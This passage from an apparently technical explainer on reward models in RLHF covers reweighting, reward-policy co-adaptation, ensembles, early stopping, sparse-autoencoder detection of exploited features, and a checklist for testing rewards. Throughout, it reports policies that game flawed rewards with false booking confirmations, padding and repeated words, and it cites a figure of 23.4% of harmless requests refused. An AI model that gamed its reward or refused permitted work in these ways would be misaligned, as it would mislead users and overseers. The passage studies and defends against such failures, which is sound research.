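Here y⁺ is the reply that won the comparison and y⁻ is the reply that lost. If the current policy is three times as likely as the first policy to write the winner and twice as likely to write the loser, the pair gets a weight of 6. After training with these weights, the reward model makes its largest errors on pairs that the current policy is now unlikely to write. But the method can't correct a mistake that doesn't show up in any of the old comparisons. For example, if no pair contains a false booking confirmation, reweighting can't teach the reward model to reject one.

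The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and a chat task with short replies. A gold model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels. The table shows how often the gold model rated the trained policy's reply above the dataset's reference reply. For the middle column, Ackermann and colleagues followed an earlier method and refitted the reward to the policy's new replies, using synthetic labels.

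| Task and policy | Fixed reward | Synthetic labels | Reweighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The improvement over the fixed reward was about 9 to 11 points for summaries but about 3 for chat. Only the first row is an average of several runs.

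Much of the improvement came from changing the reference policy rather than updating the reward. Each time Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, which let it move further. In a separate single-run comparison, the fixed reward scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward scored 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. That leaves about four points for the refitted reward, while the fixed-reward results on this task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs.

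Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating, which made the weights much more even than the formula suggests. Even a pair that had become a million times as likely would count at most about 1.4% more. Although the experiment is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, it does little to show that the reweighting made it work.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's unlabeled replies during PPO and reports faster training than with a fixed reward.

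Updating the reward less often can work better. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, refitting it after every 100,000 training samples gave better results than refitting it after every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that the estimates of future reward, which restart with each new reward model, need time to become accurate. Freezing the reward for long stretches between updates also keeps some of the advantage that a fully frozen reward has for learners such as DQN.

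### When reward and policy drift together

An updated reward can become less accurate if nothing outside the training system corrects it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

Suppose a reward model overrates false booking confirmations and is then retrained on the policy's new replies, using its own labels with no check against the hotel's records. The false confirmations win most comparisons, so the retrained reward model learns the same mistake from more examples, and the policy writes more false confirmations.

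The synthetic labels in the table give this concern some support. They did worse than the fixed reward in three of four comparisons, even though the policies had new replies to learn from. The evidence is limited because Ackermann and colleagues had to reimplement the method from its description and gave it fewer training samples for summarization.

Even real feedback can train the reward incorrectly if it contains the flaw, which is why freezing the reward was safer in Opryshko and colleagues' control tasks.

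An experiment with video shows both the benefit of updating and the need for an anchor. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Under a fixed reward, the average score of generated videos rose from 0.67 to 0.78 over 1,000 steps, while that of real videos stayed near 0.55, so the gap doubled from about 0.12 to 0.24. Over the same period, the model's benchmark scores fell from 68 to 28 for motion and from 67.9 to 64.2 for image quality.

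Their own method updates the reward model about ten times for each update of the generator. The reward model learns to score good real videos above both the generator's current output and poor-quality real videos. With only the first comparison, it could learn to recognize real footage without measuring its quality. The dialogue equivalent would be to include human clerks' botched bookings as negative examples.

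With this method, the gap between generated and real scores stayed near zero. That alone proves little, because the generator's score-based reward stops once a generated video scores as high as the matching real one. The benchmark average, which is better evidence, was 81.4 before training, 80.6 after 500 steps with the fixed reward, and 84.1 after 600 steps with the full method.

Updating the reward was not enough by itself. When Su and colleagues had the generator aim for a fixed high score, without the extra term that keeps its output close to real videos, its average rose to 83.6 and then fell to 73.4 by step 750, as the videos became almost motionless. They report the fixed reward's motion score at step 500 as 54 in one place and 67 in another, but the collapse is much larger than that discrepancy.

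This video study is only indirect evidence about text. A fixed reward may fail faster for video, because the generator received gradients directly through the reward model and could exploit it by changing its output very slightly, whereas a language model has to change whole words.

### What other safeguards fix and cost

Ensembles reduce errors that differ from one reward model to the next. If five models make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their scores reduces the typical error to about 45% of that size. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share, such as a preference for long replies learned from the same labels. The system also has to run all five models on every reply.

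According to Wang and colleagues, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) showed that ensembles can substantially reduce overoptimization in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. But it matters how the scores are combined. If five models give a false booking confirmation scores of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1.8, but a more cautious method would use the lowest score, 0. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, using either the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling all the labels. Averaging worked much better in the two-room grid, perhaps because the errors there were arbitrary scores for cells the original policy had rarely visited.

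Early stopping limits the damage from any kind of error if developers have an independent measure of quality. Baldo and colleagues' counseling policy, trained on the reward model alone, peaked at 3.69 on an outside benchmark and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. Their story-writing policy peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8. By then, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic".

Stopping early would not have improved the reward. With evolving penalties, policies trained with the same reward models peaked at 3.92 and 62.1, so stopping early would have missed some of the possible improvement. Developers also have to evaluate the policy many times during training. If they use a benchmark to choose the best checkpoint and then report its score on the same benchmark, they will overstate its quality, because the peak score is partly luck.

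Inspecting the reward model can show what it is paying for. A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum of hidden numbers that are hard to interpret. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses these numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any reply. The reward is then approximately

R(x, y) = Σᵢ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y) + c

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i, ωᵢ is its fixed weight and c is a constant. They flag a feature if its average contribution to replies known to exploit the reward is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution.

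For a reward that favored long replies, this method flagged 22 features, including ones for repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. The total contribution of the flagged features could also detect exploitation. In three test settings, this total ranked a random exploiting reply above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of exploitation, so designers must already know what the fault looks like. Beigi and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that they inspect the reward only after a policy has trained on it.

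Designers can then subtract the flagged part of the reward or put a limit on it. A weighted sum subtracts a fixed multiple. A constraint instead maximizes the rest of the reward while keeping the average flagged part below a limit ε. Beigi and colleagues enforce it with a penalty weight λ that adjusts itself during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(average flagged reward − ε))

The penalty grows while the policy is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and an average of 0.5, λ rises by 0.03 in one step.

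The weighted sum and the constraint worked about equally well. In one test, the model refused 23.4% of harmless requests after ordinary training, 8.2% with the weighted sum and 8.8% with the constraint. The constraint mainly saves designers from finding a good penalty weight, though they still have to choose ε. Because it limits only the average, the policy can still exploit the reward badly in a few replies. Han and colleagues' proposal to count P[Love] only for helpful replies avoids this weakness, because its condition applies to each reply separately.

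### Testing a reward before freezing it

Designers can combine checks from these experiments into a procedure, although none of the experiments used all of them.

1. Set aside an independent measure of quality, such as people's ratings of whole conversations or the hotel's record of bookings. Don't use it to fit the reward.

2. Score difficult pairs of replies. They should include a true and a false booking confirmation, two replies with the same meaning in different words, and mistakes that a fairly good policy makes. Wang and colleagues describe Evaluator Stress Tests, which compare how much a score changes when only the formatting changes and when the content gets worse. A useful reward should respond much more strongly to the content.

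3. Add up the rewards over whole dialogues. With any repeat penalty included, a completed booking should earn more than a dialogue that loops or ends early.

4. Look for overrated replies without training a policy. Sample many replies from the starting model, pick the highest-scoring one, and increase the number of samples step by step. If people's ratings of the chosen replies fall while the reward rises, label those replies and refit the reward.

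5. Train several new policies on the frozen reward. At least one should start from a different base model, one should use a different learning algorithm, and one should practice with a different user simulator. Compare them with the original policy on the independent measure, and look at the worst run as well as the average. If one run in ten goes wrong, three runs will all look fine 73% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to bring that chance below 10%.

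6. Decide in advance when to stop and update. During training, have people rate a sample of the current policy's replies at regular intervals. If the reward rises while the ratings fall, stop, have people compare some of the new replies, and refit the reward to the old and new labels together. Then repeat the earlier checks, freeze the new reward, and resume from a copy of the policy saved before the decline.
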